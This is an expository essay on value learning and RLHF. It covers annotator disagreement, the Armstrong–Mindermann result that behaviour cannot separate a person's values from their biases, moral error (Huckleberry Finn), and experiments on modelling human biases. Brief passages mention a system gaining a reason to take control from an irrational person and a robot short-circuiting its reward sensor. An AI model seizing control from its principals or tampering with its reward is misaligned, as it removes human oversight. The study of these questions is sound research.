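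Methods for language models also rely on agreement. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that rates annotators by how well they match an inferred consensus and gives contested pairs less weight.

### How much disagreement is noise?

Treating dissent as noise would do little harm if nearly all disagreement came from carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreement in two sets of comparisons, each with several annotators per pair. Annotators diverged on 39 per cent of the pairs in one set and 24 per cent in the other. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, and each could have more than one. The length of the answers contributed to 38 and 44 per cent of them, and mistakes in the answers, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently,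 to 14 and 24 per cent. The researchers attributed more than 75 per cent of disagreements at least partly to things like style or an ambiguous prompt. Reward models trained on these data still scored one answer above the other by about as much when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

The researchers inferred the causes from the answers rather than asking the annotators, and they agreed with one another only moderately. Most of the causes were matters of taste, such as a preference for short answers, which is neither a slip nor a moral error. But some annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one side of that disagreement could be morally wrong.

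*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) argues that several answers can be valid at once. Asked when Malaysia became independent, for example, a person might reasonably say 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when the larger federation formed. Twenty Malaysian participants judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. Each person could accept any number of the answers. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority, so picking a single winner would discard at least one answer that most judges had accepted.

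That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65 per cent of the answers overall. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more answers that a majority accepted. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because some participants gave coherent local or practical grounds for answers that lost. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that some losing answers may be invalid, and that the vote alone does not show which.

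Other choices may not express a preference at all. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. It examines cases in which the same annotator rated two very similar items on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of these cases in one dataset and 36 per cent in the other. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

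They then examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical material. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the annotator had no real preference, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. Only one looked like a genuine but unsettled view. Because these ratings were chosen for being inconsistent, the counts do not show that most annotations lack a real preference.

The noise term accurately describes a landlord who has no preference and ticks a name just to finish the form, because setting β to 0 makes the choice random. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They conclude that a richer noise model would not be enough, because having no preference and having one that depends on wording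 call for different treatment.

But removing inconsistent people would not necessarily remove moral errors. A landlord who turns away every foreigner is consistent. If the fair landlords were less sure of themselves, and so less consistent, a filter for consistency could turn a fair majority into a prejudiced one.

Annotators may also disagree because they have different beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) found that people's preferences between two ways of acting changed with how capable they thought the machine was. Two people may both want a quick and safe journey, but the one who trusts a self-driving car may prefer a short road along a cliff, while the one who doubts its steering prefers the long way round.

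### Slips, different values and wrong values

In three hypothetical towns, the applicant with the better record gets the flat 70 times in 100. In the first, every landlord goes by the record but writes down the wrong name 30 per cent of the time. In the second, the flats have gardens, and 30 per cent of landlords always choose a keen gardener over someone with a slightly better record, which we can assume is reasonable. In the third, 30 per cent of landlords always choose the local applicant.

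Asking more landlords about each case would only measure the 70 per cent more precisely. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of how people label hateful and offensive posts, has the same problem. With three annotators per post, a two-to-one split could reflect a real difference in what people consider hateful or offensive, or one person misreading the post. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons between two answers cannot identify the mix of preferences in a varied group, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

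Asking the same landlord twice distinguishes the first town from the other two. If slips are independent, a careless landlord gives the same answer both times in 58 per cent of cases (0.7² + 0.3²). In the other two towns, the answers always match. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each comparison with just one more by the same person moves training part of the way towards the average reward. But asking twice won't reveal a slip that happens every time, as when a landlord flinches at every unfamiliar name and so gives the same unintended answer twice.

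If we know which landlord gave each answer, we can find lasting patterns even when each landlord answers each of many cases only once. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) used a statistical model to separate the difficulty of each item, each annotator's general tendencies, and the way particular pairs of annotators agree or clash. In its case study, much of the disagreement was systematic. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that annotators judging how sentences relate had persistent habits, with one calling the relation neutral more often than the others did. Such methods could pick out the 30 dissenters in the garden town and the 30 in the prejudiced town, but could not show that only one group is morally wrong.

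Knowing people's reasons would help to identify what the noise term absorbs. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that comparisons of two answers show neither why someone preferred one nor whether the reason was valid. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a project on labelling toxic comments, annotators reviewed their disagreements and classified each as an error, a difference of interpretation, or no real conflict. Before the review, they had given identical answers for between 34 and 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside compatible answers, agreement was at least 72 per cent on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings of the comment.

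Landlords could explain themselves in the same way. One might write that the garden needs looking after, and another that the flat should go to a local. A prejudiced landlord could falsely give the garden as the reason. Even with honest answers, someone would have to judge that wanting a gardener is acceptable and wanting a local is not.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that RLHF assumes raters give a morally correct signal, when even coherent and locally accepted preferences often do social harm. If all 100 landlords preferred locals, they would not disagree, so the fitted model would contain no noise and the prejudice would go entirely into the reward.

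## Can a flexible model of human bias stand for wrong values?

A flexible enough bias model can account for any wrong value, including one that everybody holds. Noise could not turn a fair reward into the landlord's 90 choices, but a planner can, because it may turn a reward function into any behaviour. The planner can also produce those choices from an unfair reward, so the choices alone give no reason to attribute the prejudice to the planner. A designer has to decide that the fair reward is the standard before the prejudice can count as a bias.

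### Two descriptions of the same landlord

The model that fitted all the landlord's choices put the prejudice in the reward function, as a penalty of 1.75 units for being foreign, and used a Boltzmann planner with β = 2.94. Write r(a) for the value of applicant a's record, and let F(a) be 1 for a foreigner and 0 for a local. The probability of choosing a is then proportional to

exp(2.94 × [r(a) − 1.75F(a)]).

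We can also move the penalty from the reward to the planner. The reward is then r(a) alone, and the planner subtracts 1.75 units from each foreigner's reward before choosing with the same β. The formula stays the same, so both descriptions make the same predictions in every case, however many people apply.

The two rewards imply opposite advice about a better-qualified foreigner, however, and different estimates of how much the landlord needs help. The landlord loses 1 unit in 90 of every 100 mixed cases under the fair reward, an average of 0.9, and 0.75 units in the other 10 under the prejudiced reward, an average of 0.075. A system pursuing the fair reward would therefore gain twelve times as much by making the decision itself as one pursuing the prejudiced reward. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a system serving an irrational person's reward function has a reason to take control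 from that person.

More data cannot settle which description is right. Suppose a designer initially assumes that the two reward functions are equally likely and that one landlord in ten has a planner that docks foreigners, regardless of the landlord's values. Once the choices have ruled out the combinations that don't fit, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the prejudiced reward, and another million choices won't change them. If the designer had initially assumed that nine landlords in ten had the docking planner, the odds would be 9 to 1 in favour of the fair reward.

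Armstrong and Mindermann's formula for the probability of a policy π, if the reward function is R, shows where the designer's opinion enters:

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R, p)P(p).

The sum runs over every planner p, and P(p) is the probability the designer gives to p before seeing any behaviour. Without P(p), the left side is undefined, and the behaviour cannot be evidence for or against any reward function.

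### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The landlord's two descriptions are an instance of a general theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the environment and the person's whole policy, so further observation would add nothing. They call a planner p and a reward function R compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

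Observing the landlord's choices can rule out some planners, such as one that always picks the first name on the list, but it cannot rule out any reward function. To see why, let p be the planner that outputs the landlord's policy π whatever reward function it receives. Then p outputs the same choices whether we give it the fair reward or a reward for flooding the flats.

A planner that ignores its reward is a poor account of anybody, and Armstrong and Mindermann call such solutions degenerate. They describe three:

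- The indifferent planner always outputs π, and goes with a reward of 0 for everything. On this account, the landlord wants nothing and acts from pure habit.
- The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. It goes with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy would do and 0 for anything else, so the landlord's only aim is to do exactly what the landlord does.
- The negated greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and goes with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy would do and 0 for anything else. The landlord hates every decision and always makes the most hated one.

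A negated pair can be built from any planner p and reward R. The planner −p reverses the sign of the reward before applying p, so −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R therefore gives p(R). This means every account of a person has a counterpart, with the opposite values and the opposite kind of competence, that fits the person's behavior equally well.

All the accounts in this table fit the landlord's behaviour perfectly.

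| Planner | Reward function | What a system maximising the reward does when a foreigner has the better record |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 2.94 | Record, less 1.75 for being foreign | Picks the local |
| Docks foreigners 1.75, then Boltzmann, β = 2.94 | Record only | Picks the foreigner |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Has no reason to pick either |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever the landlord does | Copies the landlord |
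| Negated greedy | −1 for whatever the landlord does | Does the opposite of the landlord |

The system in the last row would give the better-qualified foreigner the flat 90 times in 100. But it would also pick the worse of two local applicants 95 times in 100, so it treats foreigners well only by accident.

### How much a system could lose

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the danger by regret, which is the total reward a system could have obtained under the true reward function minus what it obtains. They take their bound from an earlier theorem about machines that receive false reward readings, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). The paper gives the example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot might suspect the shower reading and bake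 cakes instead, but if any reading could be false, the cake reading might be the false one.

Their proof pairs each possible reward function with its opposite, under which a state worth 0.9 becomes worth 0.1. If every kind of corruption is possible, some corruption makes the two look identical to the robot. A good total under one of them is then a bad total under the other, and nothing the robot does can secure a good total under both. Armstrong and Mindermann carry this over to human behaviour, treating a person's biased choices as the corrupted signal. For any policy π that a system might follow,

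max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R).

The left maximum is over all reward functions R, and the right one is over all reward functions and all policies π′. In words, every policy has a worst case at least half as bad as the worst outcome any policy could produce.

Suppose a system must choose between a foreigner and a local, knowing that one of them is worth 1 and the other 0 but not which. If it always picks the foreigner, it may lose the full unit. A coin toss loses half a unit on average, whichever of them is worth 1, and no other rule has a lower worst-case average loss.

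This theorem is about worst cases when every reward function is still possible, and it gives no estimate of how likely those cases are. Everitt and colleagues get their positive results by assuming that the readings are true in certain safe states and false in only a limited number of others. A designer could similarly trust the landlord's choices between locals and allow for systematic error everywhere else. This would recover the value of a good record, but only because the designer already knew where the landlord goes wrong.

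### Why simpler explanations don't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this preference, known as Occam's razor, would rule out the degenerate accounts. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

The simplest planner and reward function that fit a person are the pair with the shortest program. Applying that planner to its reward function gives the person's policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest compatible pair. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so a reasonable account of a person and the reversed version are about equally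 complex.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved both results for what they call reasonable programming languages, meaning those in which the conversions are short. They leave it to intuition how short the conversions must be. Someone could invent a language in which the correct account of the landlord has the code "0" and every other account runs to thousands of pages. But in ordinary languages, finding the action with the highest reward takes only a loop and a few comparisons, so the condition is easy to accept.

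They conjecture, but do not prove, that the account people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they argue for this informally. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they offered for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of every such bias in every situation. They also point out that thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple method for separating people's aims from their errors.

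These arguments show that a reasonable account would be long, but human behaviour is complicated too. The shortest program that produces this behaviour might do so using the person's real values and biases, in which case the reasonable account would be the simplest one. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of code halves a program's probability, so even a 20-bit advantage would make one account about a million times as probable as another. The case against Occam's razor therefore depends heavily on the conjecture.

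For the landlord, however, the truth of the conjecture makes little difference. Both descriptions contain a record, a penalty of 1.75 and a β of 2.94, and they differ only in which part contains the penalty. If one were a few bits shorter, that would reflect a detail of the programming language and have no bearing on how anyone should treat foreign applicants.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that adding a program's running time to its length does not remove the degenerate pairs. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone fails because a reward of 0 is as simple as possible, and limiting the planner alone fails because the greedy planner is very simple. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would not rule out an account that treats the landlord as indifferent in mixed cases and greedy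 in local ones, because that account divides the complexity between the two parts.

Machine-learning engineers rarely use Kolmogorov complexity and instead discourage complicated models with other penalties, a practice known as regularisation. In a note introducing Armstrong's online essay on the same result, Rohin Shah wrote that the proof does not clearly extend to all such methods, although he thought it suggested that they would fail too.

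### Why prediction can't supply the error model

Christiano reached a similar conclusion without theorems. His "easy goal inference problem" is to work out what someone wants from a complete table of their behaviour. It is "easy" because it removes every practical obstacle, but he still regarded it as unsolved.

The two descriptions of the landlord make identical predictions, so an engineer cannot choose between them by the usual method of checking a model's predictions. The choice still matters because a system keeps whatever the error model leaves out. It would discard the landlord's prejudice under the description that counts it as error and keep it under the other.

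Christiano doubted that modelling people's imperfections would be any easier than completely modelling their behaviour. He also doubted that science would supply a standard to measure those imperfections against. He suggested that the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone trying to learn human values is looking for.

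He accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but did not expect them to work for designing a city or running a company. Choosing tenants also looks like a narrow domain, with a short list of applicants and a single decision, but the problem still arises because people disagree about the goal. In driving, by contrast, a driver who misses a turning and a passenger who notices will usually agree that it was a mistake.

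### Normative assumptions

A designer needs a normative assumption to choose between accounts that fit equally well. For Armstrong and Mindermann, such assumptions include beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

To account for moral error, a learner must infer what the landlord values from what the landlord does, and then infer what is right from what the landlord values. An assumption that allows the first inference may not allow the second.

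Commenters on Armstrong's essay suggested assumptions that hardly anyone would object to. One proposed requiring that the planner be much better than chance at obtaining its reward. Another had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich, and argued that this was enough to reject any reward function that favoured self-injury. Armstrong replied that such tests eliminate particular reward functions but leave very many others. In Armstrong's view, adding enough examples to single out the right reward function would amount to writing that function by hand.

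The requirement that people be good at getting what they want would favour the landlord's prejudiced reward. In 200 cases, 100 of each kind, the landlord picks the option with the higher prejudiced reward 185 times and the option with the higher fair reward only 105 times. The knife test can't distinguish the two rewards either, since both are compatible with making a sandwich.

Another natural assumption is that people's real values are the ones they profess. If the landlord sincerely says that only the record should count, a learner that makes this assumption puts the record in the reward function and the penalty in the planner. The landlord's prejudice then counts as an execution error, which a system would correct. If the landlord sincerely says that flats should go to locals, the same learner puts the penalty in the reward function.

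### Huckleberry Finn

Trusting what people profess can also make things worse, as an episode in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* shows. Huck is rafting down the Mississippi with his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck grew up in rural Missouri, where people regarded slaves as property, and he believes that helping Jim wrongs Jim's owner, Miss Watson. Deciding to turn Jim in makes him feel "light as a feather". But when two men hunting for runaway slaves ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck says he is white. He then blames himself for being too weak to do right.

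A learner that trusted Huck's stated principles would infer a reward for returning Jim to slavery. It would treat Huck's lie to protect Jim as an execution error, like a gym-goer turning back at the door, and a system that helped Huck live up to his principles would hand Jim over. Trusting stated principles over behavior works for a landlord whose habits fall short of good principles, but it fails for Huck because his principles are wrong and his kindness leads him to act against them.

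Philosophers disagree about what moved Huck. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, interprets the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. All of Huck's arguments favour turning Jim in, and only his feeling for his friend weighs against it. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, calls doing the right thing against one's own best judgement "inverse akrasia", from the Greek word for weakness of will. Arpaly favours the interpretation that Huck has gradually come to see Jim as a person like himself, without putting it into words, and so acts for a morally good reason without knowing that it is one. If so, his concern for Jim belongs in the reward function, and the mistake is in his stated principles.

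In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton doubts that Huck was so sure he was doing wrong. For a reading tour that began in 1895, Twain added a line in which Huck, paddling away from the raft, can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. On this interpretation, what Huck professes depends on when someone asks. Before he set out, he would have said he ought to turn Jim in. A few minutes later, he would not have known what to say, so the rule would give a learner no definite reward function.

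The same problem arises in a case that does not depend on how we interpret a novel. Arpaly's later paper, also titled *Moral Worth*, describes an ordinary man called Ted who thinks drinking is immoral. He sees that a friend is in a crisis and would find it easier to talk over a drink, so he buys one for each of them. If buying the drinks was right, a system that held Ted to his professed morality would have stopped him from helping.

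Trusting people's sympathies instead would give the right answer in Huck's case but fail in others. Bennett gives the example of a mother whose sick child clings to her and screams at the sight of a doctor. Sympathy alone would lead her to keep the doctor away, but her judgement that the child needs an examination is the better guide. Sympathy may also be missing where people need it most. Bennett describes Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, as overriding his sympathies in the name of a wicked morality. Holton replies that Himmler had no sympathy for his victims to override, since the same speech that Bennett quotes confined real decency to people of German blood. If Holton is right, trusting Himmler's sympathies would not have corrected his values.

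When we say that either rule gives the wrong answer, we rely on our own view of what Huck or the mother should do. Bennett defines a bad morality as one whose principles he deeply disapproves of, and he acknowledges that he cannot prove his own is better. A designer who tests a normative assumption on cases like these also relies on a moral view they cannot prove is better.

### What people say and how their brains work

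Asking people what they value does not avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's formal problem, because the answers count as behaviour too. A complete policy covers everything a person would do in any situation, including what they would say to a questioner, and the indifferent planner fits the answers as easily as it fits the person's choices.

If we assume that people know their own values and report them honestly, their answers are evidence about those values. This assumption is often reasonable. If the landlord says in an anonymous survey that only the record should count, anyone who puts the prejudice in the reward function must also explain why the landlord misreported it. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and other research in which people were partly blind to their own biases. Even if the landlord's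 answer is honest and accurate, a learner can infer from it only what the landlord values, and those values may be wrong.

Another reply is that knowledge of the brain could show how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann allow for this and give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to the winner. If Alice wants money, her strong cards have led her to think she will probably win. If she is in love with Bob and wants to flatter him by losing, his confidence has led her to think he will probably win. Both explanations fit the same call, although their reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

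If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether it calls when it expects to win or when it expects to lose. This works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance. Brains have no labels, so someone has to decide which activity represents a belief and which represents a want.

Even a fully labelled program can leave open what a machine wants. Armstrong's essay describes a simple machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second one instead. Pressing the switch again sends it back to the first button. We know the machine's entire program, but we could still say that the switch forces it away from what it wants, that the switch frees it to do what it always wanted, or that the switch changes what it enjoys.

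Suppose a scan showed that a foreign name makes the landlord uneasy, and that this unease lowers the landlord's opinion of the applicant before the landlord considers the record. A designer might decide that such gut feelings interfere with a person's values and belong in the planner. This would correct for the landlord's prejudice. But the same decision would also class Huck's feeling as interference when he "just felt sick" as he paddled off to betray Jim.

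### Agreement about mistakes

People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation, since behaviour alone cannot support such judgements. They hope that building a few of these assumptions into a system would let it infer the rest from data. Researchers have since tested planners that a system partly learns for itself.

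This approach requires that people share enough of these assumptions and that the shared ones are correct. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves cite evidence of disagreement. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

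Where people do agree, their agreement is most useful in cases like missed turnings, because the driver's own aims determine what counts as a mistake. It is much less useful when a whole community holds the wrong value. Holton quotes Twain's recollection that when he was a schoolboy in Missouri, he heard nobody speak against slavery, the local papers printed nothing against it, and the preachers taught that God approved of it. A learner that took its normative assumptions from that town would have classed Huck's decision to protect Jim as a mistake.

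## What have systems that model human biases recovered in experiments?

In simulations, systems given the rough type of mistake a person makes have recovered the person's reward function well, often better than systems that treat every mistake as noise. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the reward function or chose the bias in advance, so they already knew which behaviour was a mistake. This is a fair test of whether a system can recover a reward function despite execution errors, but it does not test moral error, because the reward the researchers wrote was also their standard of success.

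### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), an early study, modelled imaginary people whose choices of where to eat could go wrong because they had false beliefs or, like the gym-goer, discounted the future hyperbolically. Their simulated town has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice sets off for the cafe, which she values more overall than donuts, but her route passes a donut shop and she goes in. Beth has similar preferences but knows that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

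A false belief could also explain Beth's route. If the noodle shop was closed and she did not know, she may have gone there first and settled for the cafe.

Evans and colleagues' program evaluated these explanations together. It started with a range of possibilities for how much a person likes each restaurant, which ones the person believes are open, how steeply the person discounts, and how noisy the choices are. It then used Bayes' rule to find the combinations that best explained the route. In one test, a person ate donuts on two outings and went to the cafe on a third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the cafe. A version without discounting inferred a preference for donuts and treated the trip to the cafe as noise.

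The researchers had no true preference to check this against, so they showed the same three outings to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Better support comes from another experiment, in which the researchers showed 120 people either Alice's route or Beth's, after two earlier outings that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

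The program therefore explains behaviour much as people do. Human judges are a reasonable standard for inferring what someone wants for lunch, but if they were the standard for inferring values, they would pass on any error they shared, as Twain's neighbours in Missouri would have done. Evans and colleagues named finding a different standard as a priority.

False beliefs could also explain the landlord's 90 choices. Suppose the landlord cares only about how good a tenant someone will be, but believes that foreigners turn out 1.75 units worse than their records indicate. This belief produces exactly the same choice probabilities as the prejudiced reward. New information could help distinguish the two explanations. If the landlord learns that foreign tenants are just as reliable and starts judging applicants by their records, the cause was probably a mistake of fact. If the landlord accepts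 this information and still picks locals, a false belief about tenants cannot be the explanation.

### Learning the planner from data

Evans and colleagues had to list the possible biases in advance, and a real person may have one that isn't on the list. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner itself with a neural network. An unrestricted planner can make any reward function fit any behaviour, so they needed assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows the person's reward function in some tasks.

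They tested both versions on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. Some people planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each kind also had a noisy counterpart. The system saw 8,000 demonstrations. In the version with known rewards, the researchers revealed the reward function for 7,000 of them, and the system had to infer the rest. In the other version, the system first trained its planner to imitate a perfect one, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

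Shah and colleagues scored each system by planning perfectly with the reward function it had inferred and measuring how much of the available true reward the resulting plan obtained.

| How the learner modelled the person | Share of available reward obtained, average over all simulated people |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann noise | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
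| Learned the planner, starting from a near-perfect one | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner, with no such start | 2.6% |

The system in the last row predicted behaviour well but failed to recover the rewards. For the overconfident people, it correctly predicted 72.8 per cent of actions in new grids, compared with 63.7 per cent for the same system with a near-perfect start. Yet acting on its inferred rewards obtained only 2.6 per cent of the available reward, compared with 86.7 per cent for the version with the near-perfect start. Christiano had described this problem in theory, as had Armstrong and Mindermann.

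The learned planners also lost some reward because the neural network planned imprecisely. When the person was optimal, a learner that assumed so and used an exact planner obtained 98.1 per cent of the available reward, about 10 percentage points more than the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine learning with what people already know about human biases.

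Suppose we gave the landlord's choices to each version of this system. The version that starts from a near-perfect planner would favour the prejudiced reward, since the landlord is good at getting locals into flats. The result from the version with known rewards would depend on which reward the designer supplied for the training cases. If it was the fair reward, the system could learn a planner that is biased against foreigners, and then correct for that bias in new cases. The system would instead learn that the landlord is competent, and keep the penalty against foreigners, if the designer supplied the landlord's prejudiced reward. Shah and colleagues could supply the right reward in their experiments because they had written it themselves.

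### Why an irrational person can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person can reveal more to a learner than a perfectly rational one, if the learner models the irrationality correctly. They had expected the rational person to be the easiest to learn from.

One of their examples is a grid with a reward of 4 on the far side of a hole and a smaller reward, worth 1 or 0, nearby. A perfect planner goes around the hole to the larger reward in either case, so an observer learns nothing about the smaller one. A planner who looks only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so an observer who knows the planner is short-sighted can tell which value it has.

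Noise can help in the same way, by revealing how strongly a person prefers one option. A perfectly rational commuter takes the lake road every day whether it is better by 1 unit or by 10. A commuter with a known β of 1 takes it about 73 times in 100 if it is better by 1 unit, and almost always if it is better by 10.

Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including noise, optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion, in 20 small random worlds. The learner knew the kind and strength of each bias. Every kind except the one based on loss aversion revealed more about the reward function, at some strength, than perfect rationality did. Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead removed about half of the learner's uncertainty about which one was correct, compared with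 less than 1 per cent for a driver who planned seven steps ahead.

This advantage disappears when the learner has the wrong model. A learner that treated systematic biases as Boltzmann noise sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, though, a learner whose model had the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise.

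Chan and colleagues simulated people rather than recruiting them because an experimenter cannot assign someone a bias or directly observe anyone's true reward function. People could report what they value, but the experimenters would have to assume which biases affected the reports, and nothing in the experiment would correct a wrong assumption.

The result also applies to bad values. If a landlord's decisions have a known bias, that bias may help a system measure the landlord's prejudice more precisely.

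### When the bias model is wrong

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans collected examples of how a wrong model of a person leads to wrong conclusions about the person's values. In one, someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, and a learner that assumes people know the opening hours infers that this person likes walking. In another, someone takes a drug widely known not to work. They may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about their values.

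They also simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. Doing the work lowers the person's utility by 1 unit. After six days of waiting, a learner that assumed noisy but otherwise optimal choice assigned a very high probability to finishing the task being worth less than 1 unit to the person. When the person did the work, the learner attributed the whole episode to noise, and its estimate returned almost to its initial value. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the person not caring about the task.

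Checking predictions may not expose such errors. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A system that infers the goal but gets some details wrong could easily do worse.

Some errors in the model are harmless, such as a wrong β. But Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that a learner with a wrong discount rate, or a wrong model of what actions lead to, may not rank policies correctly. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even the smallest error in either can do a great deal of damage, though they had earlier expected it to do little. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for those that rank all policies identically,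 to 1. However small the error in the discount rate, for some true reward functions the learner infers one about 0.5 away.

For example, suppose a landlord can spend 900 units on a new roof this year and gain 1,001 next year. The landlord counts next year's reward at 0.9 of its value, so the roof is worth 0.9 × 1,001 − 900 = 0.9 units. With β at 1, the landlord chooses it 71% of the time. A learner that knows the cost but assumes a discount rate of 0.91 would infer from those choices that the gain is only 990. If a system then uses this figure with the landlord's real discount rate, it calculates the roof's worth as 0.9 × 990 − 900 = −9 and refuses it, even though the landlord wants it.

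The error is serious here because two large amounts nearly cancel, which would not happen in many problems. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the worst cases, as long as the true reward function is not ruled out.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more optimistic. They too proved that a tiny error in the model can cause a very large error in the reward, at least when actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. But their proof invents a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions that the learner happens to observe, which they thought unlikely in practice. They then proved a more encouraging result:

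expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × gap between model and behaviour.

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the situations the person visits. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that a person who already prefers an option never switches away from it when its reward rises. Under this condition, a more accurate model of people lowers the largest possible expected error, and halving the gap halves that error.

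Skalse and Abate objected that Hong and colleagues had not established when the condition holds, and that they measured error by the squared difference between reward functions. That difference can be small even when two people have opposite preferences. Suppose one landlord values a better record at 0.01 and another at −0.01, so that they rank the applicants in opposite orders. With β at 1, the first picks the better record 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%, so someone using a slightly wrong model could mistake one for the other. The mistake could matter even though these landlords hardly care about the record, because landlords who care a great deal but choose very carelessly could make the same choices.

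In the experiments of Hong and colleagues, the estimated reward became more accurate as the model of the person improved. Most of these experiments used simulated biases, but one used data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The learning algorithm had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players, then gave the algorithm models that mixed this program with a near-perfect pilot. The more closely the model matched the players, the more accurately the algorithm located the pad.

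The errors in this experiment were human, but the researchers chose the goal of landing on the pad and could reasonably assume that the players shared it. If a player had wanted to crash, the researchers would have mistaken that preference for poor piloting.

More recent work has found problems even when the person makes no mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream, who may enjoy vegetables or may dislike them and eat them for their health. Common reward learning methods tend to attach reward to the vegetables in either case, because people choose partly based on the consequences they expect.

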